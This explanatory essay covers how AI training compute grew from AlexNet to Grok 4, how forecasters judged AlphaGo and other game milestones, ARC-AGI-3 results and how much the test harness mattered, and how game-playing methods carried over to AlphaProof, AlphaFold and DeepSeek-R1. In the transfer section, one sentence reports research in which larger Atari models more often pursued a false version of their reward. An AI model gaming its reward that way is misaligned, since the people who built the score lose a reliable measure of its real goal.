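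Lohn and Musser disagreed with Lyzhov about when the slowdown began, although both were looking at GPT-3. Lohn and Musser thought the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" until 2020, because GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about five times less than the 20,000 their trend line predicted for the largest model on the day of its release. But a line with the same doubling time that starts from AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days in October 2017 reaches about a million by that day, nearly 300 times what GPT-3 used. The results differ because Lohn and Musser's line gives about 36 petaflop/s-days for October 2017, roughly a fiftieth of what AlphaGo Zero used.

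### What developers did next

The estimates below come from OpenAI (AlexNet), Carey (AlphaGo Zero) and Epoch AI (the language models). They cover the largest training runs with a reasonable public estimate, except for a few that briefly held the record in between.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Average growth per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | |
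| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 12-fold |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 1.3-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 4.4-fold |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4.0-fold |

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's language model Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It used about 3,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months over the 93 months between the two models, it would have grown by a factor of about 170 million. It actually doubled between 11 and 12 times, or about once every eight months.

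Secret training runs could not have kept the 2018 trend going. The trend would have required a run of nearly 3 × 10^31 FLOP by July 2025. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. At Grok 4's rate of computation per H100-hour, a run on the 2018 trend would occupy every AI chip in the world for about 90 years.

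Brockman's forecast was wrong by a similar margin over a shorter period. It implied a training run of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2023, roughly 1,600 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Amodei and Hernandez's more cautious forecast is harder to grade because they said only that the trend might continue. That was reasonable given the data they had, but according to the record above, the trend had already ended when they published.

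Training compute was also late in approaching Carey's childhood level. Grok 4 came within about 12% of it in mid-2025, three and a half years after the trend would have reached it.

Growth slowed long before spending reached Carey's limits. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, a fortieth of what Carey thought a private company could afford. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). That is a tenfold rise about every 2.6 years, roughly half as fast as Carey calculated. Even in 2025, the largest known run cost less than 0.1% of that year's corporate AI investment.

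### Why the slowdown didn't last

Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling had to end within two or three years, but wrong to expect that growth in compute would then matter much less. They wrote that future progress would depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute, and that developers would probably continue to shift from building the largest models to adapting existing ones. They suspected that OpenAI had already made this shift, which would explain why GPT-4 was taking so long, but OpenAI trained GPT-4 the same year they wrote this.

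They even came close to predicting GPT-4's training compute. For illustration, they defined "GPT-4" as a model with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3, and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million. That amount of compute is only about twice Epoch AI's estimate for the real GPT-4. The calculation showed that another large increase was affordable, but it had little effect on their conclusion, which depended on the cost of following the old trend. Growth of 4.4-fold a year is also very fast, but it costs far less than growth of 11.5-fold a year. Over five years, compute grows about 1,600-fold at the slower rate and about 200,000-fold at the faster one.

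The obstacles they identified were also less severe than they seemed. Grok 4's estimated cost is about $85 per petaflop/s-day, less than a fifth of their price. The price probably fell further than this, because they assumed that chips always ran at full speed. Developers also coordinated far more chips. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would keep 100,000 chips busy for more than three months, and Epoch AI thinks larger clusters have been the biggest source of compute growth since 2018.

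Some analysts still expected a lasting slowdown after more data came in. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes slower growth in training compute for the largest models in the early 2020s and apparently weakening demand for them. Growth did fall from its 2010s rate, but weak demand doesn't fit what followed.

### How AlphaGo Zero distorted the trend

AlphaGo Zero helps to explain both the overestimate in 2018 and the underestimate three years later. Suppose that training compute for the largest ordinary systems grows fivefold a year, or 3,125-fold over five years. If the last system on the list uses 100 times as much compute as others of its time, the total rise becomes about 300,000-fold, and the average growth looks like 12.5-fold a year, even though the underlying growth is still fivefold.

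Sevilla and colleagues studied 123 systems, compared with 15 in the 2018 analysis, and found two groups. In the first, which included most systems, training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. The second began with AlphaGo in late 2015, and its systems used two to three orders of magnitude more compute than the first group's trend predicted. They think this group appeared because large companies had started to spend far more on single experiments. A line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero starts in the first group and ends in the second, so its yearly growth rate includes this one-time jump in spending.

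One extreme point has less effect on a line fitted to all the data than on a line drawn between the first and last systems. If 15 systems are spread evenly over five years and compute grows fivefold a year, a final system that uses a hundred times more compute than the trend predicts raises the fitted growth only to about sevenfold a year. So AlphaGo Zero alone can't explain all of OpenAI's result. But several other systems near the end of OpenAI's list were also unusually large, including a translation system at 79 petaflop/s-days. The list favoured systems that used a lot of compute, so it would include systems from the new group as soon as they appeared.

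Using AlphaGo Zero as the starting point makes later growth in training compute look too slow. Training compute grew about 2.8-fold a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, compared with 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4 and fivefold a year over the nearly 13 years from AlexNet to Grok 4.

AlphaGo Zero used so much compute partly because it learned through self-play, and most of that compute went into simulating games to produce training data. For this reason, Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Zero and a related system, AlphaGo Master, from its preferred estimate of recent growth, saying that they "single-handedly warp the trend". It estimates that training compute for the largest models since 2018 grew 4.2-fold a year without the two systems and 3.3-fold with them.

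The stall between 2017 and 2020 also hid rapid growth in language models, which started out using far less compute than the game-playing systems. Between June 2017 and May 2024, the compute used for notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year. They caught up with the largest systems of any kind around the time of GPT-3, and after that the compute used for the largest language models grew about fivefold a year. Lyzhov was right that the record had barely moved, but language models were about to take it over and keep raising it.

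Separating the two groups did not solve the forecasting problem either. Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of the large systems was doubling only about every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year, though they warned that they had few data points and had chosen the group partly by intuition. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest model in March 2023, but GPT-4 used six times as much.

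### How well a longer record predicts

In 2024 Epoch AI revisited the trend with 333 training compute estimates for models released since 2010. It recommended a growth rate of four- to fivefold a year as the best summary of the recent past and a baseline for the near future. It showed that extrapolating from GPT-3 at this rate predicts the training compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra to within a factor of about two.

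That test is weaker than it looks because the growth rate was calculated from data that included the models being predicted. Epoch AI repeated the exercise with data from before GPT-3's release. In that data, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models as a whole and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. A forecaster in 2020 who used those two rates would have predicted between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the upper end is nearly nine times the lower.

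Grok 4 provides a better test, since it came out more than a year after Epoch AI's analysis. Gemini Ultra used an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, so growth of four- to fivefold a year predicts between 4.5 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^26 for July 2025. Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 is within that range. This is only one model, and its compute estimate relies on vague public statements from xAI. Still, the forecast was much more accurate than any of the earlier ones, and it used a slower trend based on many more systems.

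### When the best model isn't the largest

The best models are no longer necessarily the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Each previous generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its initial training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

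Epoch AI explains the reversal by a change in how OpenAI trained its models. Language models first learn to predict text (pre-training) and are then trained further to make them more useful (post-training). Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods for reasoning then let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI did not yet know how to use these methods at GPT-4.5's scale and was under competitive pressure to release something soon, so it applied them to a smaller model.

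OpenAI's total spending on research compute, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A developer that runs many experiments before each release can use less compute for the final run even as its total use grows. The record that began with AlexNet counts only final runs, so it has become a less complete measure of the resources used to develop a new model.

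Epoch AI expected this shift to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing fast enough to soon become a large share of the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the model ranked first on the organization's index of AI capabilities that month. But Grok 4 is still the largest known training run, and the public record does not show whether GPT-6 used more compute than GPT-4.5.

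Recent figures are also much less certain than the ones OpenAI collected in 2018, when most developers confirmed them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish details of several of their largest models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, Epoch AI gives a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, based partly on a remark that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The top of that range is about nine times the bottom, a difference equal to a year and a half of growth in training compute at the recent rate.

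Stanford HAI notes that Epoch AI can infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores when there is too little information for either of OpenAI's two methods. These estimates may be good enough for tracking how large models have become. But they assume a relationship between compute and performance, so they can't be used as evidence of how much compute improves performance.

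## Whether the game-playing milestones could have been foreseen

Compute records show that the game-playing systems of the late 2010s were unusually large, but not whether their victories could have been foreseen. Games are a good place to check this because programs had played rated humans for years before they beat the champions, which gave forecasters trends to work with. A few forecasters made predictions about Go in advance.

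### From Deep Blue to AlphaStar

The table lists the best-known milestones. A core-hour is one processor core working for one hour, and a TPU is a chip that Google designed for AI.

| System and developer | Date | Result | Play or computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (IBM) | May 1997 | Beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ | About 200 million positions a second |
| DQN (DeepMind) | 2013–2015 | Scored over 75% of a human tester's score in 29 of 49 Atari games | About 38 days of play per game |
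| AlphaGo (DeepMind) | October 2015 and March 2016 | Beat European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0, then Lee Sedol 4–1 | About 30 million games of self-play |
| Libratus (Carnegie Mellon) | January 2017 | Beat four professionals at two-player poker over 120,000 hands | About 15 million core-hours |
| AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind) | October 2017 | Beat the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee 100–0 | 4.9 million games of self-play in three days |
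| AlphaZero (DeepMind) | December 2017 | Won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish | 5,000 TPUs generating games for several hours |
| OpenAI Five (OpenAI) | April 2019 | Beat OG, the world champion Dota 2 team, 2–0 | About 45,000 years of play |
| Pluribus (Carnegie Mellon and Facebook) | July 2019 | Beat professionals at six-player poker | 12,400 core-hours |
| AlphaStar (DeepMind) | October 2019 | Ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players | 32 TPUs for 44 days per agent |

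Deep Blue won mainly by looking at more positions than earlier chess programs could. IBM's engineers wrote its rules for judging a position largely by hand, and special chips applied them very quickly. Better software would have needed far less hardware. hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that a modern version of Stockfish plays at Deep Blue's level on a 1994 personal computer.

DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game, which was new, but trained a separate copy for each.

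Poker is harder to search than chess because players can't see each other's cards. Libratus played against itself, worked out after each hand how much better its other options would have done, and shifted towards those options. During a match it also calculated a more detailed strategy for the later part of each hand. Pluribus looked only a few moves ahead instead of to the end of the hand. It played a harder game than Libratus but used about a thousandth of the computing, which cost roughly $150.

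OpenAI Five used an existing reinforcement learning method on a much larger scale to play a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. AlphaStar first learned from recordings of human games, then trained in a league of agents, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others. It reached StarCraft II's top league, but this result is less conclusive than the rest because that league has hundreds of members, and a place in it doesn't show that AlphaStar could beat the best of them.

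### How AlphaGo worked

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and it is very hard to write a rule for judging who is ahead. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, puts the number of possible positions at 10^170. The best earlier programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many quick, partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that tend to win. AlphaGo kept the search and added two neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple connected units.

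1. The policy network proposes moves. DeepMind first trained it to predict what strong human players did in about 30 million recorded positions.
2. The value network looks at a position and estimates who will win.
3. Tree search combines them. It follows the moves that the policy network rates highly, judges the resulting positions with the value network and some quick playouts, and passes the results back up the tree. AlphaGo then plays the move that the search explored most.
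4. Self-play improves the networks. The policy network trained against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind then took one position from each of about 30 million self-play games to train the value network. (Hassabis mentions only "hundreds of thousands" of games, but that is too few for this step.)

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games AlphaGo had trained on and learned only from self-play, starting with random moves. DeepMind also removed the playouts and most of the hand-written Go features, and merged the two networks into one. The search usually finds a better move than the network proposes alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choice. The improved network then made the next search stronger. AlphaZero applied nearly the same procedure to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

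### Whether AlphaGo was a jump

After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". In March 2016, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the jump looked smaller after adjusting for hardware, data and effort.

Brundage relied on Elo ratings, which use the difference between two players' ratings to predict results. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%, and a lead of 800 points gives about 99%.

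DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. The smallest version Brundage discusses used 48 CPUs (ordinary processors) and one GPU, and was rated about 2,200. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and was rated well over 3,000. So additional hardware alone took the same program from amateur to professional strength. Brundage says that on one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly better than the leading earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, and possibly no better than the newest version of Zen.

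The gains from hardware also shrank quickly. DeepMind's published ratings are 2,181 for one GPU, 2,890 for eight and 3,168 for 280. The first three doublings added an average of about 240 points each, while the next five or so added only about 55 each, even though the number of CPUs also rose fortyfold. An average over the whole range would have greatly overstated the gain from the next doubling.

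Brundage made similar adjustments for data and effort. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games, and 15 to 20 people worked on it, compared with one or two on Facebook's Go program, darkforest. Other programs were also improving fast. Darkforest had gained two or three amateur grades in a few months, and Zen briefly reached a high amateur rank in January 2016 after its developer reportedly added neural networks.

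The historical record does not include these adjustments. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots games between leading programs and people, and warns that the hardware varied enormously. The programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs against Fan Hui less than a year later. A trend line through these results therefore reflects both better programs and more powerful computers.

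But there is a good case that AlphaGo's method was also a real jump. The eight-GPU version ran on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and was about as good as Fan Hui, a professional. The largest version of darkforest used 64 GPUs, though fewer CPUs, and only played like a strong amateur. Even the one-GPU version of AlphaGo was about 250 points above Crazy Stone in DeepMind's ratings, which gives it an expected score of about 81% against that program.

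AlphaGo Zero supports this case. It won every game against the version that had beaten Lee, using four TPUs to the earlier version's 48. Training it took an enormous amount of compute, but the hardware it used during play can't explain the result.

Another objection is that almost any result can look predictable if the analyst chooses the trend afterwards. The Astral Codex Ten archive's entry *AlphaGo* quotes a complaint that people can dismiss AlphaGo by drawing an Elo trendline through the earlier tree-search programs. The same caution applies to Brundage's adjustments, which he made after the Fan Hui match. They show that someone who knew how much hardware and effort DeepMind would use should have been less surprised, but few people outside the company knew that before the match.

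AlphaGo seems to have been a large improvement in method, made to look even larger by a sudden increase in resources. Human ability also occupies a fairly narrow range, so even steady progress can cross it quickly. Brundage found that Atari systems were close to human level for only a short time around 2014 and 2015. By March 2016, their average score was about six times the human one.

### What forecasters expected

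In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake the best human players in four years. Brundage counts this prediction as off by one year. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, thought it would take another decade or more. Yamashita's simple extrapolation was more accurate, even though Coulom knew far more about Go programs than most forecasters.

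Yamashita was also somewhat lucky. Progress slowed after he made the forecast, and Brundage thinks anyone who repeated the calculation a year before AlphaGo would probably have predicted a later date. Still, Brundage doubts the calculation would ever have given a wait of ten years.

Other experts were less pessimistic than Coulom. Michael Bowling, who had led work on poker programs, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. The game developer Alex Champandard recalled a gathering of game AI experts who generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Their forecast was useful because they had identified the event that would break the trend. Hassabis still describes AlphaGo as arriving "a decade before many experts thought possible", but Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of what experts had expected.

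Brundage also made his own forecast. DeepMind's hardware tests had given AlphaGo two seconds a move, and he extrapolated the results to about five minutes a move, roughly what it would have against Lee. This gave a rating of around 3,500, close to Lee's. The estimate holds even at the lower return on hardware of 55 points per doubling. Five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, or about seven doublings, which would raise the rating from 3,168 to about 3,550. DeepMind was also improving the program, so Brundage concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

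AlphaGo won 4–1, which fits his forecast but is a weak test of the hardware calculation. Against an evenly matched opponent, AlphaGo would do at least that well about 19% of the time, and DeepMind had changed the networks and their training as well as the hardware. DeepMind later rated the version that beat Lee about 600 points above the one that beat Fan Hui. The ratings aren't an independent check, because DeepMind used the results of both matches to set the scale, but a gain that large probably took more than extra thinking time.

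For Go, a trend in one measure gave a reasonable date, and adjusting for hardware and effort explained much of the gap. But even within one game, a change of method can make a trend misleading. *performance trends in ai*, written in January 2017, reports a rating of only 2,412 for Giraffe, a 2015 chess program that used deep learning. That was about the level of chess programs in the late 1990s. The post notes that such programs might improve over time, but no one could have predicted from Giraffe's rating that AlphaZero would beat Stockfish eleven months later.

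### Why success at one game says little about other tasks

The Go ratings could not have shown when computers would write good essays or drive safely. Brundage distinguished between general methods and general systems. Deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with neural networks, was becoming a general method, since developers could apply it to Atari games, robotics and dialogue. But each resulting system was still narrow, and he described the progress as "general approaches for building narrow systems". DQN's design worked across dozens of games, but a copy trained on one game could not simply start playing another.

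Brundage asked whether people should be surprised if Google soon announced a personal assistant with strong language skills, trained on its huge datasets, and said this was difficult to answer. He had just made a numerical forecast for a Go match, but he had no comparable trend for language.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests of AI reasoning, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a high score on a known task doesn't show how well a system would learn something unfamiliar, because developers can raise the score with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) applies this criticism to Go, arguing that AI reached superhuman performance there through shortcuts based on memorisation.

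The amount of practice supports Chollet's point. Someone who plays ten games of Go a day for 40 years plays 146,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played more than 30 times as many in three days. "Memorisation" seems too strong, since AlphaGo had to play well in positions that nobody had reached before. But those positions all belonged to the same game, with the same rules and board.

This argument limits what anyone can infer from a victory at Go, but it doesn't show that bought skills are unimportant. If a company can buy skill at a valuable task, customers may not care how much practice the system needed. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that investment will pay for automation one area at a time, starting where developers can collect enough knowledge and check answers exactly. Games meet both conditions unusually well. More money could therefore produce many more such achievements without producing them in every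 task.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how efficiently AI systems learn new games. Each game takes place on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and has several levels. The system gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The foundation keeps most of the games private and makes them different from the public examples, so developers can't easily train for them.

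Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation included only games that at least two of them solved completely. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore does not mean that a typical person would solve every game.

The foundation scores each completed level by dividing the human number of actions by the system's number and squaring the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. The foundation also stops a system after five times the typical human number of actions, so a completed level normally earns at least about 4%.

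When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Under these rules, a score that low means it completed very few levels, not that it finished the games slowly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two newer models, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Anyone who extended this trend would have predicted almost no progress.

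Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one setup and 99.9% with another.

These setups, called harnesses, are the software that connects a model to the game, and they differ mainly in what they let the model remember. In the Standard harness, the model can carry written notes forward to later turns, but its hidden reasoning disappears after each turn. If it works out a rule and doesn't write it down, it may have to work it out again. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. Human players have a similar advantage because they usually remember why they made their last move.

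ARC Prize also ran Astra with different amounts of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the condensed record of earlier turns probably accounts for much of the difference.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. But the adapter used for the 99.9% score relies on features that any developer can call and that are useful for many kinds of long tasks. The 99.9% therefore seems a better guide to what Astra can do, and the 62.7% to how much models had improved since the spring.

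There were earlier signs that memory and setup were holding models back. In the foundation's own early tests, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game with a specially built harness, but scored 0% on another game with or without it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping hidden reasoning and condensing conversations tripled GPT-5.6's scores. NVIDIA later said that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. As with AlphaGo, people who looked only at the headline trend missed how much a change in resources could improve performance.

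Before launch, the test's designers wrongly expected that AI systems would keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The run that scored 99.9% was still expensive, at $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game completed.

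By Chollet's standard, this is a more impressive result than AlphaGo's, because Astra needed little experience with each new game. But the result doesn't show how much of Astra's skill came from earlier training. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that developers could train on huge numbers of similar games, and says this kind of training probably happened with the earlier ARC-AGI tests, perhaps by accident. In its report on Astra, ARC Prize doesn't say whether OpenAI did this. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people do.

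By November 2026, several other models had also nearly solved the test. ARC Prize lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2. It doesn't say which harness produced each score, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 is far above Astra's best result on the Standard harness, so the list isn't limited to Standard results.

Success on the earlier tests was a poor predictor of these scores. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of grid puzzles with worked examples, but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's October model, V4.1 Flash 1017, scored 78.1% on the puzzles and 5.81% on the games.

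## From games to real-world use

The game victories are better evidence about the future if the methods behind them later proved useful outside games. Demis Hassabis claims they did in his March 2026 retrospective, which traces three later DeepMind systems to AlphaGo's approach: AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements; and AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs. He calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture.

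The technical papers describe much looser connections for two of the three. The table also includes three other systems that people often link to the game-playing work.

| System | Tree search | Learning by trial and error | Main link to the game-playing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof (2024) | Yes | Yes | AlphaZero's method, with steps in a proof as moves |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | No | No | Some of the same people, plus neural networks and Google's chips |
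| AlphaEvolve (2025) | No, but it keeps and varies the best programs | No | The general idea of searching for good solutions |
| Google's data-centre cooling (2016) | No | No | The same company and neural networks |
| OpenAI's robot hand (2018–2019) | No | Yes | OpenAI Five's learning algorithm and code |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | No | Yes | Rewards for success, without self-play |

### What DeepMind's later systems reused

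AlphaProof works much like AlphaZero. Hubert and colleagues turned proof-writing into something close to a one-player game (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). The board is an unfinished proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Each move adds a step, and the system wins when Lean accepts the proof. As in AlphaZero, a neural network guides a tree search and learns from the proofs the search finds.

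A proof has no opponent, so DeepMind couldn't rely on self-play for practice material when training AlphaProof. Instead, the company used a language model to turn about a million written problems into some 80 million statements in Lean, a formal language for proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system solved a fourth, enough for a silver medal. People first translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while the human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

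AlphaFold 2 is probably the most useful of the three systems, and it uses the least of AlphaGo's method. Jumper and colleagues trained it mainly on protein structures that laboratories had already worked out (*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). The nearest thing to self-play was a stage in which the network predicted structures for about 350,000 other proteins and then trained on its most confident predictions. Nothing confirmed that those predictions were correct, whereas the final score of a Go game confirms who won.

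The AlphaFold paper lists David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Oriol Vinyals, who led the work on AlphaStar, among its authors. AlphaGo's fame may have helped DeepMind hire people and keep its funding, though that is hard to measure. AlphaFold also depended on a public archive of roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had built up over about fifty years. No total of AI investment includes the cost of that archive, so AlphaFold is a poor example of how much the field achieved on its own small budget.

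AlphaEvolve takes only a general idea from AlphaGo. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a loop in which a language model suggests changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for the next round. The language model doesn't learn from the results. Hassabis singles out AlphaEvolve's new way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. It needs 48 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices, while the standard fast method needs 49.

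DeepMind had already tried a system much more like AlphaGo on the same problem. AlphaTensor, which Fawzi and colleagues described in 2022, treated matrix multiplication as a one-player game and applied AlphaZero's method to it. For 4 × 4 matrices, it matched the old record for ordinary numbers and beat it only in arithmetic limited to 0 and 1. In this case the language model, which drew less on AlphaGo, did better than the game-playing method.

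AlphaZero's method has made a small contribution to ordinary software. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) describes using it to write very short sorting routines, which programmers added to a C++ standard library.

### Cooling systems, a robot hand and language models

DeepMind announced its work on data-centre cooling in July 2016, four months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so the two projects must have overlapped. The cooling work did not use self-play. DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how much energy a data centre would use under different settings, then used the predictions to recommend the best settings. It reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. By 2018 the software was changing the settings itself every five minutes, and the savings averaged about 30%.

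The robot hand reused far more, since OpenAI trained it with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and code as OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system. That algorithm, PPO, later helped train InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, to give answers that people preferred. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) tested the method for learning from people's preferences on Atari games and simulated robots several years before companies used it for chatbots.

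Developers now also use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics and programming. Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give an unusually full account of how the Chinese company DeepSeek did it. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a simple program checks whether the final result is right or the code passes its tests. Training then makes the better answers more likely, according to how far each one stands above the others:

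advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, four of them correct, and a correct answer earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward, and the model has no difference to learn from. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

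With this kind of training, an early version of DeepSeek's model went from 15.6% to over 70% on a US mathematics competition. Guo and colleagues also tried tree search in the style of AlphaGo but gave it up. A language model chooses each word or piece of a word from more than 100,000 options, far more than a Go player has, and the team couldn't train a network to judge half-finished answers reliably.

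Language model developers therefore reused mainly the general method of trying, checking and adjusting. Reinforcement learning is much older than AlphaGo, so this can't be credited entirely to the game victories. But they showed that the method worked at a very large scale, and they left companies with algorithms, software and experienced staff.

### Why transfer is uneven

Trial and error works unusually well in games because they have a clear score, can be simulated cheaply and exactly, and allow as much practice as a developer can pay for. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota 2 every day for weeks.

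Most work lacks at least one of the advantages that games provide: a clear score, an exact simulation and repeated attempts under the same conditions. A teacher has no score that captures what a pupil has learned, and a surgeon has no exact simulation of a patient. A company can try a new strategy only once in a given year's conditions. Even a score that looks right can be a poor measure of the real goal. VentureBeat describes research in which larger models trained on the Atari game Riverraid became more likely to pursue a false version of the reward.

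Practice on this scale also produces skills that depend heavily on the training conditions. According to Luca Weihs, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, even slight changes to a game make such systems play worse. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its games against the public, but within days players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. Opponents outside games, such as fraudsters trying to get past a bank's detection system, could search for weaknesses in the same way and would have more reason to do so.

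AlphaProof fits this explanation well. Lean provides the score and is also an exact simulator, since any proof it accepts is valid. The only other thing DeepMind needed was enough problems, and it could generate those.

The robot hand is a better test because it had two of the three features, a clear score and plentiful practice, but lacked an exact simulation. Akkaya and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, gave it about 13,000 years of simulated experience, the same order of magnitude as OpenAI Five. No simulator reproduces the friction and flex of a real rubber-tipped hand, so they varied the simulated physics at random, hoping that a policy that could handle all the versions would also work on the real hand.

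The training partly carried over to the real hand, which solved the cube in 60% of attempts from an easier scramble and 20% from the hardest ones, with ten attempts of each kind. A conventional program chose the face turns, so the hand only had to carry them out. OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team by 2021, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said a shortage of data had held the work back. Since the algorithm, laboratory and amount of practice were similar to the Dota project's, the inexact simulation is the most likely reason for the worse result. Fragile hardware and OpenAI's growing interest in language models probably also affected the decision to stop.

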